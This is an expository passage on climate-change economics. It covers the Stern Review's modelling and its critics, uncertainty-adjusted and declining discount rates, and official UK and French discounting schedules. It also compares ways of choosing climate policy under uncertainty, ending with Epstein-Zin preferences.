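The Stern Review ran the model 1,000 times. In its growth scenario, consumption per person rises from about $6,000 in 2001 to $79,000 in 2200, or 1.3% a year. Warming averages 3.9 °C in 2100 and 7.4 °C in 2200. A "high-climate" variant assumes that natural carbon sinks weaken and that thawing permafrost and wetlands release methane. These changes add 0.4 °C by 2100 and 1.2 °C by 2200. Nobody knew how likely each variant was, so the review reported them separately.

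The Stern Review calculated the welfare from consumption in every run. With an elasticity of 1, welfare is the logarithm of consumption, so losing 1% of consumption reduces a rich generation's welfare as much as a poor one's. The discount rate then depends on growth in each run. Some earlier studies, including Hope's, had used a discount rate set outside the model for all runs. Dietz and colleagues point out that this assumes growth that does not occur in the worst runs, and so probably understates the damage.

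The team then averaged welfare over the runs and asked what permanent percentage cut in consumption, starting today, would lower it by the same amount. If population is constant and losses are small, the answer is roughly a weighted average of the losses in all future years:

$$\text{permanent loss}\approx\int_0^\infty \delta e^{-\delta t}\,d(t)\,dt$$

Here $\delta$ is pure time preference and $d(t)$ is the share of consumption lost in year $t$. Stern set $\delta$ at 0.1% a year, solely to allow for the possibility that humanity dies out. Taken literally, this rate implies about a 10% chance of extinction per century. PAGE2002 stops in 2200, so the team assumed the percentage loss stays at its 2200 level forever. The years after 2200 get 82% of the weight with $\delta$ at 0.1%, but would get 5% with $\delta$ at 1.5%.

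This resolves a puzzle raised by Nordhaus (2006) in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*. In the high-climate variant, the permanent loss is 14.4%, even though average losses are below 1% of output in 2050, 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200. The years after 2200 contribute 11.3 percentage points of the permanent loss (82% of 13.8%). Losses before 2200 and aversion to risk make up the rest.

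Tol and Yohe (2006), in *A Review of the Stern Review*, split the main estimate into its parts. Together with the high-climate variant, they show how the range of 5 to 20% arises:

| Damage included | Permanent loss of consumption |
|---|---|
| Markets only | 2.1% |
| Plus discontinuities | 5.0% |
| Plus health and ecosystems | 10.9% |
| Plus the high-climate variant | 14.4% |
| Plus extra weight on losses in poor countries | about 20% |

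Tol and Yohe say that 40 to 50% of the damage falls after 2200. The weights above imply a much larger share, about nine-tenths.

The Review also gave a preliminary estimate of the social cost of carbon for 2001, about $85 per tonne of CO2 (about $312 per tonne of carbon) in 2000 dollars.

### The critics' arithmetic

Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, reduces the whole argument to one question. Is it worth giving up 1% of output now to avoid losing 5% of output in a century? If output grows at a rate $g$ and the discount rate is $r$, then

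$$\frac{\text{benefit}}{\text{cost}}=5\,e^{100(g-r)}$$

Stern's values give a discount rate of 0.1 + 1 × 1.3, or 1.4%, and a ratio of 4.5. Weitzman thinks most economists would accept 2% for time preference, 2 for the elasticity and 2% for growth. These give a discount rate of 6% and a ratio of about 0.1, so the same project clearly fails.

With an elasticity of 1, the growth rate does not affect the result. Faster growth makes 5% of future output a larger sum, but it raises the discount rate by the same amount, so the gap between $r$ and $g$ is always 0.1%. Weitzman calls this stacking the deck.

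His formula also shows that the damage and cost estimates matter less than the discount rate. He considers Stern's 5% estimate of the damage high and the 1% estimate of the cost low. But with damage of 3% and a cost of 2%, Stern's discount rate still gives a ratio of 1.4. Keeping Stern's damage and cost but raising time preference from 0.1% to 2% lowers the ratio to 0.7.

Weitzman objects to Stern's values mainly because people do not behave as if they held them. A family that plans for all its descendants and can earn 6% a year on its savings would save 98% of its income under Stern's time preference and elasticity, compared with a third under Weitzman's. Stern argues that saving behaviour is a poor guide to what we owe future generations, and Weitzman accepts that this argument may have some merit.

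Market evidence also supports the critics less than it first appears to. Shares have returned about 7% a year and short-term US government debt about 1%, which is close to Stern's rate. When Weitzman solved for the preferences that would explain both returns in the standard model, he got a time preference of 151% a year and an elasticity of 150, values that no economist would use in a climate model.

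Nordhaus argues that a modeller who wants to match market returns cannot choose time preference and the elasticity separately. If capital earns 6% and consumption grows by 2%, an elasticity of 1 requires time preference of 4%, while an elasticity of 3 requires zero. Stern chose low values for both. Nordhaus adds that treating generations equally is one of several ethical positions. Another is that each generation should leave its successors at least as much capital as it inherited, which is compatible with many discount rates.

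Nordhaus also gives an example of where near-zero time preference leads. Suppose scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.01% of output every year from 2200 onwards. By the Review's method, removing it would be worth 15% of a year's world consumption today, about $7 trillion. At a time preference rate of 0.1%, all the years after 2200 together count as much as about 820 years like the present one, so a loss of 0.01% in each adds up to 8% of one year's consumption, or twice that if the population doubles. He finds this absurd. Dietz and colleagues also say that so much weight on the distant future is "of particular concern", given how the method extends losses beyond 2200.

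The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta likewise traced the Review's conclusions to its discounting. Tol and Yohe agree that discounting is the main reason the damage estimates are so high, but they consider the choice of rate open to legitimate debate. They criticize other parts of the analysis more harshly. PAGE2002 assumes that societies remain as vulnerable to climate change as they are now, even as they grow thirteen times richer. Yet malaria and diarrhoea, for example, are cheap to control once a country has developed. The Review also assumes that nobody learns anything more about the climate for centuries. Yohe estimated that this assumption accounts for about 20% of the damage.

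They also accuse the Review of counting risk twice. They say the Review team took its figures for catastrophe from estimates of what people would pay to avoid one. Those estimates already include risk aversion, which the team then added again. Dietz and colleagues instead describe the figures as loose ranges based on an IPCC report. If that is right, the double-counting charge fails, although the figures are still guesses.

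Another of their objections holds wherever the inputs came from. The Review compared the total cost of climate change with the cost of limiting greenhouse gases to the equivalent of 550 parts per million of CO2. But cutting emissions only slows warming, so it cannot avoid the full 5 to 20% loss. The Review also endorsed the British government's existing target without searching for the best one, even though the Review's damage estimate per tonne was three times the government's previous figure. Tol and Yohe still thought there was a good economic case for starting to cut emissions immediately.

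### How much the treatment of risk added

The reply about risk rests on the comparison of modes, means and full distributions in PAGE2002 by Dietz and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the Review's modelling. With Stern's time preference and elasticity, they got these permanent losses:

| Method | Main climate variant | High-climate variant |
|---|---|---|
| Every input at its mode | 3.5% | 4.6% |
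| Every input at its mean | 8.0% | 11.0% |
| Full distributions, welfare of average consumption | 10.4% | 12.7% |
| Full distributions, average welfare | 11.1% | 14.7% |

In the main variant, moving from the first method to the last adds 7.6 percentage points to the permanent loss. Raising the rate of time preference from 0.1% to 1.5% reduces the loss by almost the same amount, 7.8 points.

The comparison is fair only to critics who would have set every input at its mode. Of the 7.6 points, 4.5 come from replacing modes with means, which requires no random draws. Another 2.4 come from averaging over the full distributions, and 0.7 from aversion to risk. Nordhaus already used means in DICE, and when means are the starting point, the treatment of risk adds 3.1 points, well under half the effect of discounting.

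Percentage points are also a misleading way to divide the credit, because the two effects multiply. Dietz and colleagues repeated the first and last methods at the higher rate of time preference, for the high-climate variant:

| Pure time preference | Every input at its mode | Full distributions, average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.6% | 14.7% |
| 1.5% | 1.4% | 4.2% |

Using the full distributions roughly triples the loss at either rate of time preference, and lowering the rate more than triples it with either method. Together, the two changes raise the loss tenfold. But the full distributions add 10.1 percentage points to the loss at the low rate and only 2.8 at the high one. Dietz and colleagues concede that a low rate of time preference "is almost always needed" for uncertain dangers in the distant future to matter. The effect of the damage function's shape also depends on the discount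 rate. At Stern's rate, raising the damage exponent from 1 to 3 increases the loss from 5.4% to 33.3%, but most of the extra damage comes after 2100, so a higher rate would give it less weight.

### Hope's reconciliation

Five years after the Stern Review, Hope used PAGE09 to estimate a mean carbon cost of $106 per tonne of CO2, which looked reassuringly close to the Review's $85. To test whether the agreement was real, he started from the Review's version of PAGE2002 and changed its assumptions one after another. With 100,000 runs, the Review's inputs gave a mean of $81.

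| Change, added to those above it | Mean, $ per tonne of CO2 |
|---|---|
| Stern Review inputs | 81 |
| PAGE09's scenario for growth, population and emissions | 33 |
| Tonne emitted in 2010 instead of 2001 | 40 |
| PAGE09's time preference and elasticity | 15 |
| 2005 dollars instead of 2000 dollars | 17 |
| Damage valued at EU incomes | 73 |

He then worked backwards from PAGE09, giving it the Review's climate inputs and more optimistic assumptions about adaptation, which lowered the mean from $106 to $56. The remaining gap, between $73 and $56, comes from structural changes to the model that he could not undo. So the two headline figures were similar only because several large changes happened to cancel out.

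These runs support the critics on discounting, since Hope's new discounting values divide the cost by 2.7. The runs understate the critics' case, because those values were still moderate. With 2% growth, their averages give a discount rate of about 3.4%, far below Weitzman's 6%.

But the socio-economic scenario, with its smaller future population, reduces the cost by almost as large a factor, and it had played little part in the argument. When Hope changed only the emissions and kept the Review's population and incomes, the mean cost was still $72.

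The reconciliation cannot settle the dispute about risk because every run in it used full probability distributions. The closest evidence comes from PAGE09, where the mean cost of an extra tonne of emissions is about twice the cost when every input is set to its mean. Dietz and colleagues found a smaller effect in PAGE2002, where using full distributions instead of mean inputs raised the loss by about 40%, though their figure covers all climate damage rather than an extra tonne.

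### One elasticity with three jobs

Risk and discounting are hard to separate because the elasticity of marginal utility governs both, as well as the weight on losses in poorer regions. Weitzman accuses the Review of inconsistency because its concern for the world's poor calls for a high elasticity, but its concern for the future calls for a low one, since our descendants will probably be much richer than we are.

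Raising the elasticity can therefore move the result in either direction. With time preference at 0.1%, Dietz and colleagues got these permanent losses:

| Elasticity | Main climate variant | High-climate variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 14.7% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 13.2% |

(Elsewhere in the same paper, the 7.4% appears as 9.2%. The loss rises again at an elasticity of 3 in either case.)

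In a typical run, people in 2200 are about thirteen times as rich as people were in 2001. With an elasticity of 1, an extra dollar is worth a thirteenth as much to them as it was to people in 2001. With an elasticity of 3, it is worth only about 1/2,200 as much, so damage in such a run counts for almost nothing. In a run where climate change destroys 99% of output, consumption in 2200 is about $790 per person, well below the 2001 level. An extra dollar is then worth almost 8 times as much as in 2001 with an elasticity of 1, and about 440 times as much with an elasticity of 3.

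A few runs like this dominate the high-climate result. At an elasticity of 3, the mean loss is 13.2%, more than twice the 95th percentile of 5.3%. If the model averages consumption over the runs before calculating welfare, the loss is only 1.3%. So a critic who raises the elasticity to discount the future more heavily also makes the planner much more averse to disaster, and the second effect can be larger.

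That result is fragile. Dietz and colleagues capped damage at 99% of output, and only one or two of the 1,000 runs reached this limit. As with the floor on consumption in Weitzman's dismal theorem, the result depends on where the modeller caps losses. It is also sensitive to the rate of time preference. Raising that rate to 1.5% cuts the loss from 13.2% to 2.1%, because most of the damage occurs after 2100 even in the worst runs.

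PAGE09 replaced the Review's single values with ranges, and its range for time preference runs from Stern's figure to Nordhaus's. In *Why economic analysis supports strong action on climate change*, Dietz and Stern (2008) want models to explore value judgements systematically. The objection to PAGE09's approach is that random draws hide this exploration.

### Insurance as the better argument

Stern's team argued that critics had focused on the wrong part of the Review. According to *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (2007), the Review's case rested first on a detailed account of physical impacts, such as changes in water supply and sea level, rather than on a total from a "grossly simplistic" model. Dietz and Stern compare the cost of cutting emissions to an insurance premium. They put that cost at 1% of output, give or take 3 percentage points, and argue that the damage from climate change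 is far more uncertain and could be much larger.

Weitzman was frustrated that the Review used a model without committing to its results. But he thought insurance was the better argument, and that Stern's team had let it in "through the back door" by choosing an extremely low discount rate. The standard calculation weighs sacrifices today against benefits to descendants who will be much richer, whereas insurance is for futures in which disastrous warming keeps them from being richer. Weitzman used the IPCC's 2007 projections to put the chance of more than 6 °C of further warming within a century at very roughly 3%. Ordinary saving would be poor protection against that, since no amount of capital can replace lost species and ecosystems.

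Weitzman nevertheless preferred a slower timetable than Stern's. He wanted to raise the price of carbon steadily for a decade or two while spending seriously on research into early signs of catastrophe, and to make drastic emissions cuts later if the findings justified them. Dietz and Stern reject such a delay because greenhouse gases accumulate while governments wait. Weitzman also recognised that uncertainty about the discount rate itself favours a rate closer to Stern's than a simple average would be. He left open whether the Review would turn out to be right and, if so, whether it would have been "right for the wrong reasons".

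## How uncertain growth lowers long-run discount rates

The Stern dispute was mostly about ethics and market returns, but the Ramsey rule also requires a forecast of economic growth over a century or more, which nobody can make with much confidence. This uncertainty lowers the rate economists should use to discount a sure benefit in the distant future, whatever values they choose for pure time preference and the elasticity of marginal utility. But damage from climate change is uncertain, and if it is larger when people are richer, much of the reduction can disappear.

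### The precautionary term

Suppose a project will certainly provide one extra dollar in year $t$. If consumption has grown from $C_0$ to $C_t$ by then, the dollar is worth $(C_t/C_0)^{-\phi}$ times as much as it would be today, where $\phi$ is the elasticity of marginal utility. With pure time preference $\delta$ and unknown growth, its present value is

$$PV=e^{-\delta t}\,E\!\left[\left(\frac{C_t}{C_0}\right)^{-\phi}\right]$$

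Let the logarithm of consumption rise each year by a random amount, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $g$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. After $t$ years its total rise, $X$, is normal with mean $gt$ and variance $\sigma^2t$. The average of $e^{-\phi X}$ is then $e^{-\phi gt+\frac{1}{2}\phi^2\sigma^2t}$, so the discount rate is

$$r=\delta+\phi g-\tfrac{1}{2}\phi^2\sigma^2$$

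The last term exists because an extra dollar is worth much more to people who turn out poor. With an elasticity of 2, if consumption is certain to double, a future dollar is worth 25% as much as one today. If consumption is equally likely to stay the same or triple, it still doubles on average, but a future dollar is worth either 100% or 11% as much, an average of 56%. Society should therefore save more when the future is uncertain. Economists call this precautionary saving.

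The precautionary term is small when yearly growth shocks are independent. Arrow, Cropper and colleagues (2014) use US data from 1889 to 1978 in *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?* Consumption grew by 1.8% a year over that period, with a standard deviation of 3.6%. With an elasticity of 2 and no pure time preference, the precautionary term is 0.26 percentage points, which lowers the discount rate from 3.6% to 3.34% and raises the present value of a dollar due in a century by about 30%.

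Rare disasters have a larger effect. Arrow and colleagues cite work by Pindyck and Neng Wang on catastrophes that have about a 2% chance of striking each year and destroy 30 to 40% of consumption. They multiply the elasticity by the probability and the loss, which lowers the discount rate by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points. But this calculation includes only the reduction in average growth. After losing 30 to 40% of their consumption, people value an extra dollar 2.0 to 2.8 times as much as before, and including this increases the reduction to 2.1 to 3.6 points.

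### When average growth is itself unknown

Good and bad years partly cancel out over a century, but an error in the estimate of average growth accumulates. Suppose $g$ is the best estimate of average growth, and the true value is normally distributed around it with standard deviation $s$. The variance of total growth is then $\sigma^2t+s^2t^2$, and the discount rate for a payment in year $t$ becomes

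$$r(t)=\delta+\phi g-\tfrac{1}{2}\phi^2\left(\sigma^2+s^2t\right)$$

If $s$ is 1 percentage point and the elasticity is 2, the new term lowers the rate by 0.2 points at 10 years and 2 points at 100 years. With the US figures above, the discount rate falls from 3.3% for the near future to 1.3% for a payment 100 years away, and reaches zero for one about 167 years away.

Beyond that date the rate is negative, so society should give up more than a dollar today to provide a dollar then. This result comes from the normal distribution, which allows a small chance that the economy shrinks forever. At 100 years, the futures that carry most weight in the average have growth of about −0.2% a year, compared with the expected 1.8%. A distribution with a lower limit on growth avoids the problem. In an example by the economist Christian Gollier, average growth is either 1% or 3% a year with equal probability,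 and the discount rate falls from 3.8% today to 2% after three hundred years.

Historical data alone give weaker support for a steep decline. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a study for the British finance ministry, Freeman and Groom (2026) examined UK consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found the shocks too small and short-lived to lower long-run rates by much. Only the possibility of a lasting shift to a different growth rate produced a strong decline. Many of the people they surveyed expected growth to drop from 1.5% to 1% over the next century.

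### Averaging discount factors

Weitzman reached a similar conclusion without modelling growth. Suppose capital will earn either 1% or 7% a year forever, with equal probability. He argued that economists should average the present values that these rates imply, not the rates themselves. For a sure payment of $1,000 (with continuous compounding), this gives:

| Years until payment | Value today at 1% | Value today at 7% | Average value | Equivalent single rate |
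|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $905 | $497 | $701 | 3.6% |
| 100 | $368 | $0.91 | $184 | 1.7% |
| 200 | $135 | less than 1 cent | $68 | 1.3% |
| 400 | $18 | less than 1 cent | $9 | 1.2% |

*Discounting the distant future* (Newell and Pizer, 2003) uses the example of a payment due in 200 years. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would value the payment at 34 cents, one two-hundredth of the correct $68. After a century, compounding leaves the 7% scenario adding almost nothing to the expected present value, so the equivalent rate approaches the lowest possible rate.

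The choice of the lowest rate therefore matters at very long horizons. Adding a 1% chance that capital will earn nothing more than doubles the value of the payment due in 400 years, from $9 to $19, but raises the value of the one due in 100 years by only about 4%.

To find a realistic distribution of discount rates, Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists which rate they would use for climate projects. Their answers averaged 4%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. He used them to derive a schedule that starts at 4% for the first five years and drops to zero after 300 years.

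Arrow and colleagues, who include Weitzman, point out that some of this spread reflects disagreement about what we owe future generations, which averaging cannot resolve. Even when the answers are forecasts, the spread can overstate the uncertainty. If experts make independent and unbiased forecasts, combining them cancels many of their errors, so the discount rate should decline much more slowly than in Weitzman's schedule.

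### The Weitzman-Gollier puzzle

Gollier showed that a seemingly equivalent calculation gives the opposite result. Take a project that costs $1 today and pays a sure $100 in a century. By Weitzman's method, the $100 is worth $18 today, so the project is worth funding. But if the dollar were invested for the century instead, it would grow to $2.72 at 1% or $1,097 at 7%. The average is $550, more than the project's $100, so the project appears not to be worth funding. Averaging future values implies a discount rate that rises with the horizon, from 4.4% at 10 years to 6.3% at 100 and 6.8% at 400.

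Gollier and Weitzman (2009) resolved the puzzle in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* Both averages treat a dollar as equally valuable whichever return occurs. But if capital earns 7%, people will be much richer in a century and an extra dollar will be worth much less to them. Gollier and Weitzman therefore weight each possible future by the marginal utility of a dollar in it, as well as by its probability.

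With an elasticity of 1, people who plan their savings optimally consume the same amount today whether capital earns 1% or 7%. A dollar today is therefore equally valuable in both cases, so Weitzman's average needs no correction. By year 100, consumption is about 400 times as high in the 7% case, so a dollar then is worth only about 1/400 as much as in the 1% case. With these weights, the invested dollar grows to an average of $5.42 instead of $550. That is equivalent to 1.7% a year, exactly Weitzman's figure, and the project passes. Other elasticities change the weights, but the rate still falls towards the lowest possible return.

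The proof assumes that the return, once known, never changes. If this year's return does not help predict next year's, high and low years offset each other and the long-run rate hardly falls.

### Estimates from interest rates and growth

Newell and Pizer looked for such persistence in two centuries of US bond yields. They report forward rates, which discount a payment from one future year to the year before. These fall faster than the rates in the table above, which are averages over the whole period. (In the example with 1% and 7%, the forward rate is already 1.0% in year 100.)

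Two fitted models of interest rates both start at 4%. In one, rates follow a random walk, so a shock never fades, and the forward rate falls to 2% after 100 years, 1% after 200 and 0.5% after 300. In the other, rates drift back towards a long-run average, and the forward rate stays above 3% for 200 years. Compared with a constant 4% rate, the random walk model almost doubles the present value of climate damage, while the other model raises it by only 14%.

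The data did not clearly show whether interest rates follow a random walk or revert to a mean. The estimated persistence was 0.98, where 1 would be a random walk. At 0.98, half of a shock remains after about 34 years, so even 200 years of data contain only a few independent episodes. Newell and Pizer preferred the random walk because they considered recent interest rates a better guide to the future than rates from the distant past.

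Arrow and colleagues compare carbon costs under three discount-rate models, using damage estimates that Nordhaus published in 1994. The cost per tonne of carbon is $10.70 at a constant 4% rate, $19.50 with the random walk and $27.00 with a more flexible model that Groom and others estimated in 2007 (about $3, $5 and $7 per tonne of CO2). The 2007 model gives a higher cost than the random walk because its forward rates fall faster during the first century, even though they level off at about 2%, well above the random walk's eventual rates.

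In models that simulate growth, economists can calculate a separate discount rate for each run, as Stern's team did, instead of using a schedule. Newell and Pizer, with Brian Prest, later developed a version that keeps the link to market interest rates. They chose the two preference parameters so that the average rate matches bond yields in the near term and declines roughly as interest-rate history suggests. For a near-term rate of 2%, they set time preference at 0.2% and the elasticity at 1.24. The discount rate is then 1.4% in a run with 1% growth and 3.9% in a run with 3% growth. If the two runs are equally likely, the equivalent single rate for a sure payment in a century is about 2.1%. This is below the two rates' average of 2.7% because averaging present values gives the low-growth run more weight.

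### When damage is larger in richer futures

Calculating the rate in each run also shows whether damage falls on rich or poor generations. A richer world has more output to lose, so damage may be largest in the futures where an extra dollar is worth least. Economists measure this with the climate beta, the percentage by which the benefit of cutting emissions rises when consumption is 1% higher. A beta of 0 means the benefit does not depend on consumption, a beta of 1 means it is a constant share of consumption, and a negative beta means it is largest when people are poor, as with insurance.

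If the benefit is proportional to $C_t^{\beta}$, the same derivation as before gives the rate for discounting its expected value:

$$r=\delta+\phi g-\tfrac{1}{2}\phi^2\sigma^2+\beta\phi\sigma^2$$

The new term is a risk premium. It exactly cancels the precautionary term when beta is half the elasticity. When average growth is unknown, $\sigma^2+s^2t$ replaces $\sigma^2$ in both terms, so the premium also grows with the horizon. The discount rate then declines only if beta is less than half the elasticity. (DICE-2023's adjustments for uncertain growth and risky climate investments reflect the same two effects.)

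With Gollier's two growth rates, 1% and 3%, an elasticity of 2, no time preference and no yearly shocks, a sure $1,000 in a century is worth $69 today. If the benefit still averages $1,000 but is proportional to consumption, it is $238 in the poorer future and $1,762 in the richer one. Its value today is then only $18, the same as at a constant 4% discount rate, so uncertainty about growth no longer lowers the rate.

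But a higher beta also raises the expected damage, because damage grows with the economy. A loss of $1,000 at today's income becomes about $2,700 in the poorer future and $20,100 in the richer one. Its present value is $209, compared with $69 if the loss stays at $1,000. With a separate discount rate for each future, 88% of the $209 comes from the poorer future, whereas a constant rate of 4% would give the same total with 88% coming from the richer one.

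The sign of the climate beta depends on which uncertainty dominates. Faster growth raises both consumption and climate damage, which pushes beta up. High climate sensitivity or a steep damage function raises damage and makes people poorer, which pushes beta down. Dietz, Gollier and Louise Kessler estimated in 2018 that growth dominates and that beta is close to 1 for about the first century. They also found that a higher beta raises the total value of cutting emissions, because the increase in expected damage outweighs the higher discount rate. This does not rule out the insurance argument that Weitzman found in the Stern Review, which depends on rare futures where climate change itself makes people poor, because a single beta for all futures can hide those cases.

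Mark Moore (2018) argues that adjustments for this kind of risk are usually too small to matter, which is reasonable for short projects. With a beta of 1, an elasticity of 2 and independent yearly shocks, the premium is only 0.26 points. But if average growth is also uncertain by 1 point, the premium exceeds 2 points for payoffs a century away.

### Official schedules and time consistency

Britain introduced a declining schedule in 2003, starting at 3.5%, and based the decline on Newell and Pizer's random walk. France followed in 2005 with 4% for the first 30 years and 2% afterwards. In 2013 a French review added a risk premium proportional to a project's beta. The French ecology ministry gives the formula as 2.5% + beta × 2% until 2070 and 1.5% + beta × 3% after that. The rate falls from 2.5% to 1.5% for a project with a beta of 0, but stays at 4.5% for a beta of 1 because the higher premium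 offsets the lower risk-free rate. By 2025 France's standard rate had fallen to 3.2%, according to France Stratégie (2025), a government policy institute.

Freeman and Groom recommended new British rates in June 2026. The table compares them with the previous schedule, as HM Treasury describes it:

| Forward rate | To year 30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | Value today of £1,000 in 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
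| Previous schedule | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | £27 |
| Recommended, standard projects | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% | £45 |
| Recommended, "social insurance" projects | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% | £281 |

Social insurance projects, such as pandemic preparedness, pay off most when society is in severe trouble. Freeman and Groom would give them a risk premium of −0.5 percentage points instead of the usual 1 point. They advise against any standard rate for payments more than 125 years away, because small changes in the assumptions have too large an effect.

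Unlike the French formula, they keep the usual premium at 1 percentage point for every horizon. A constant premium is convenient, but uncertainty about average growth should raise the premium as well as lower the risk-free rate. With their elasticity of 1.25 and their estimated beta of 0.4 to 0.5 for an average public project, the simple formula implies that a rising premium would cancel about two-thirds to four-fifths of the decline in the risk-free rate.

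Declining rates can also lead a government to reverse its own decisions. Newell and Pizer imagine a government that discounts at 5% for the first 100 years and at zero after that. In 2000, it would give up $1 in 2150 to gain $2 in 2200, because it doesn't discount between those dates. If it restarts the same schedule in 2100, both dates fall within the 5% period. The $2 gain is then worth only 17 cents in 2150, and the government wants to cancel the plan even though it has learned nothing new.

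A decline that comes from uncertainty need not cause this problem. If capital turns out to earn 7%, later governments will discount at 7% and may regret an earlier project, much as a homeowner may regret buying fire insurance after a year without a fire. The governments change course because they have new information. In the Ramsey framework, plans stay consistent as long as the planner discounts welfare at a constant rate and updates the growth forecast.

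A published schedule that restarts every year without such updates is still inconsistent. Britain based its 2% growth estimate on the years 1949 to 1999, and Freeman and Groom recommended lowering it to 1.5%. The University of York (2026) reported that the government cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3% in its autumn 2026 budget and promised to review the discount rate every five years.

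## Averaging over simulations versus choosing policy under uncertainty

A government that reviews its discount rate every five years acts on what it knows now and adjusts when it learns more. Many climate-economy simulations instead draw inputs at random and find the best policy for each draw, which assumes that the planner already knows the true value of every input. Whether this assumption matters depends on what the modeller averages, because economists use "Monte Carlo" for at least three different calculations.

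### Three calculations with one name

Hope usually runs PAGE with a fixed emission path and averages the damage from an extra tonne of emissions across simulations. Nobody in the model chooses a policy, so the result doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

A modeller can instead find the best policy for each draw and average those policies, or search for the one policy that gives the best average result over all the draws. Only this last calculation requires the planner to choose before learning which draw is true.

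The last two can give quite different answers. In DICE, the cost of cutting emissions rises with the power 2.6 of the fraction eliminated, so the marginal cost rises with the power 1.6. Suppose the best cut is 50% when marginal damage is at its mean, but the true marginal damage is equally likely to be zero or twice the mean. If it is zero, the best cut is 0%. If it is twice the mean, the planner keeps cutting until the marginal cost has doubled, which happens at

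$$0.5\times2^{1/1.6}=0.77$$

The best cuts for the two cases, solved separately, are therefore 0% and 77%, which average 39%. A planner who must choose before knowing which case is true, and who cares only about the average result, compares the marginal cost with the expected marginal damage. The expected marginal damage is still the mean, so the planner picks 50%.

The 39% figure is too low as a compromise and is not the best cut in either case. A government that adopted it would lose about 6% of the expected net benefit of a 50% cut. The average is low because doubling the damage raises the best cut by only about half. Averaging also gives conflicting results for cuts and spending. The average cut is below 50%, but average spending across the two cases is 54% higher than the cost of a 50% cut, because a 77% cut costs three times as much.

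Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, point out that when a modeller averages policies in this way, only the modeller is uncertain. The calculation assumes that everyone will learn the truth before anyone has to act. It can still help show the value of that knowledge. In the example, knowing the damage in advance would raise the expected net benefit by 54%.

Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, tested the method on a version of DICE with uncertain damage. They found that averaged policies could get the size of uncertainty's effect wrong, and even its direction. The averages also conflicted, as in the example. Crost and Traeger summarise them as a larger cut but less spending, whereas Lemoine and Rudik describe the same result as a smaller cut but more spending. Lemoine and Rudik's version fits a steepening cost curve better, since a larger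 average cut would normally mean higher average spending too.

The error from averaging is not always large. In an earlier paper, *Risk and Aversion in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (2010), Crost and Traeger found that averaging gave almost the right carbon tax when only climate sensitivity was uncertain. They also note that Ackerman and his co-authors, who tested fat tails in DICE, resolved all uncertainty before each run. The Ackerman study's average of 180 years to eliminate emissions is therefore an average over planners who each knew how bad warming would be.

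Hope (2008), in *Optimal carbon emissions and the social cost of carbon over time*, used PAGE2002 to look for the single emissions path with the lowest average total of damage and abatement costs. A search program ran different paths through the random draws and kept the best one. On this path, emissions are 15% below business as usual in 2020, 60% below in 2060 and 93% below in 2100. Average damage falls from $16.1 trillion to $9.8 trillion, at a cost of about $3 trillion. The social cost of carbon falls only slightly, from $14 per tonne of carbon under business as usual to $12 (about $4 and $3 per tonne of CO2).

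This planner chooses an emissions path under uncertainty and can never revise it. Emissions in 2080 stay as planned even if scientists discover by 2030 that climate sensitivity is 5 °C.

### Policy that adjusts to what happens

A recursive stochastic model removes that restriction. The planner chooses a policy before the uncertainty is resolved, sees what happens, and chooses again at the next date. The solution is a rule that gives the best choice in every situation the planner might face.

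The modeller describes each situation with state variables, which record everything about the present that affects the future. In a climate model these include the capital stock, the carbon in the air and oceans, and the temperature. If the planner is learning about climate sensitivity, they also include the current best estimate and how uncertain it is. Let $S$ stand for all the state variables together, and let $V_t(S)$ be the most welfare the planner can expect from year $t$ onwards. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, is

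$$V_t(S)=\max_{C,\mu}\left\{u(C)+\beta\,E\left[V_{t+1}(S')\right]\right\}$$

Here $C$ is consumption, $\mu$ is the fraction of emissions eliminated, $u$ is this year's welfare, $\beta$ is the discount factor and $S'$ is next year's situation, which depends partly on chance. The computer starts with the final year, where there is no future to consider, and works backwards to the present. For example, once it has calculated $V$ for 2101 in every situation, it can find the best choice in 2100.

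The effect of uncertainty in such a model depends on which parameter the modeller treats as uncertain. Crost and Traeger found that an uncertain damage coefficient slightly reduced the best carbon tax, while an uncertain damage exponent raised it significantly. The tax falls in the first case because their version of DICE divides output by one plus the damage term. If that term is equally likely to be 0 or 1, output is either 100% or 50% of its undamaged level, an average loss of 25%. If the term is instead known to be 0.5, the mean of those two values, the loss is 33%. Uncertainty about the coefficient therefore lowers expected damage in this model, purely because of how Nordhaus wrote the equation.

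### Epstein-Zin preferences

In the standard welfare function, the elasticity of marginal utility sets both aversion to risk and the discount on a richer future, so a modeller cannot easily assume that people strongly dislike risk. With an elasticity of 10 and growth of 2% a year, the Ramsey rule would give a discount rate of at least 20%.

The economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin proposed preferences that separate the two. The planner first turns next year's possible levels of welfare, $U_{t+1}$, into one sure level, $R_t$, that would be just as good:

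$$R_t=\left(E\left[U_{t+1}^{1-\gamma}\right]\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$$

where $\gamma$ is risk aversion. If welfare is equally likely to be 50 or 150, the sure level is 75 when $\gamma$ is 2 and 54 when $\gamma$ is 10. The planner then weighs that sure level against consumption today, $c_t$. For one person, welfare is

$$U_t=\left[(1-\beta)\,c_t^{\rho}+\beta R_t^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=1-\frac{1}{\psi}$$

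where $\psi$ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing people are to move consumption between dates. In the Ramsey rule, $1/\psi$ takes the place of the elasticity of marginal utility. When $\gamma$ equals $1/\psi$, the planner makes the same choices as in the standard model.

Economists usually choose the two values to fit how people invest. Investors demand much higher returns on shares than on safe bonds, which suggests strong aversion to risk, but they seem fairly willing to let consumption vary over time.

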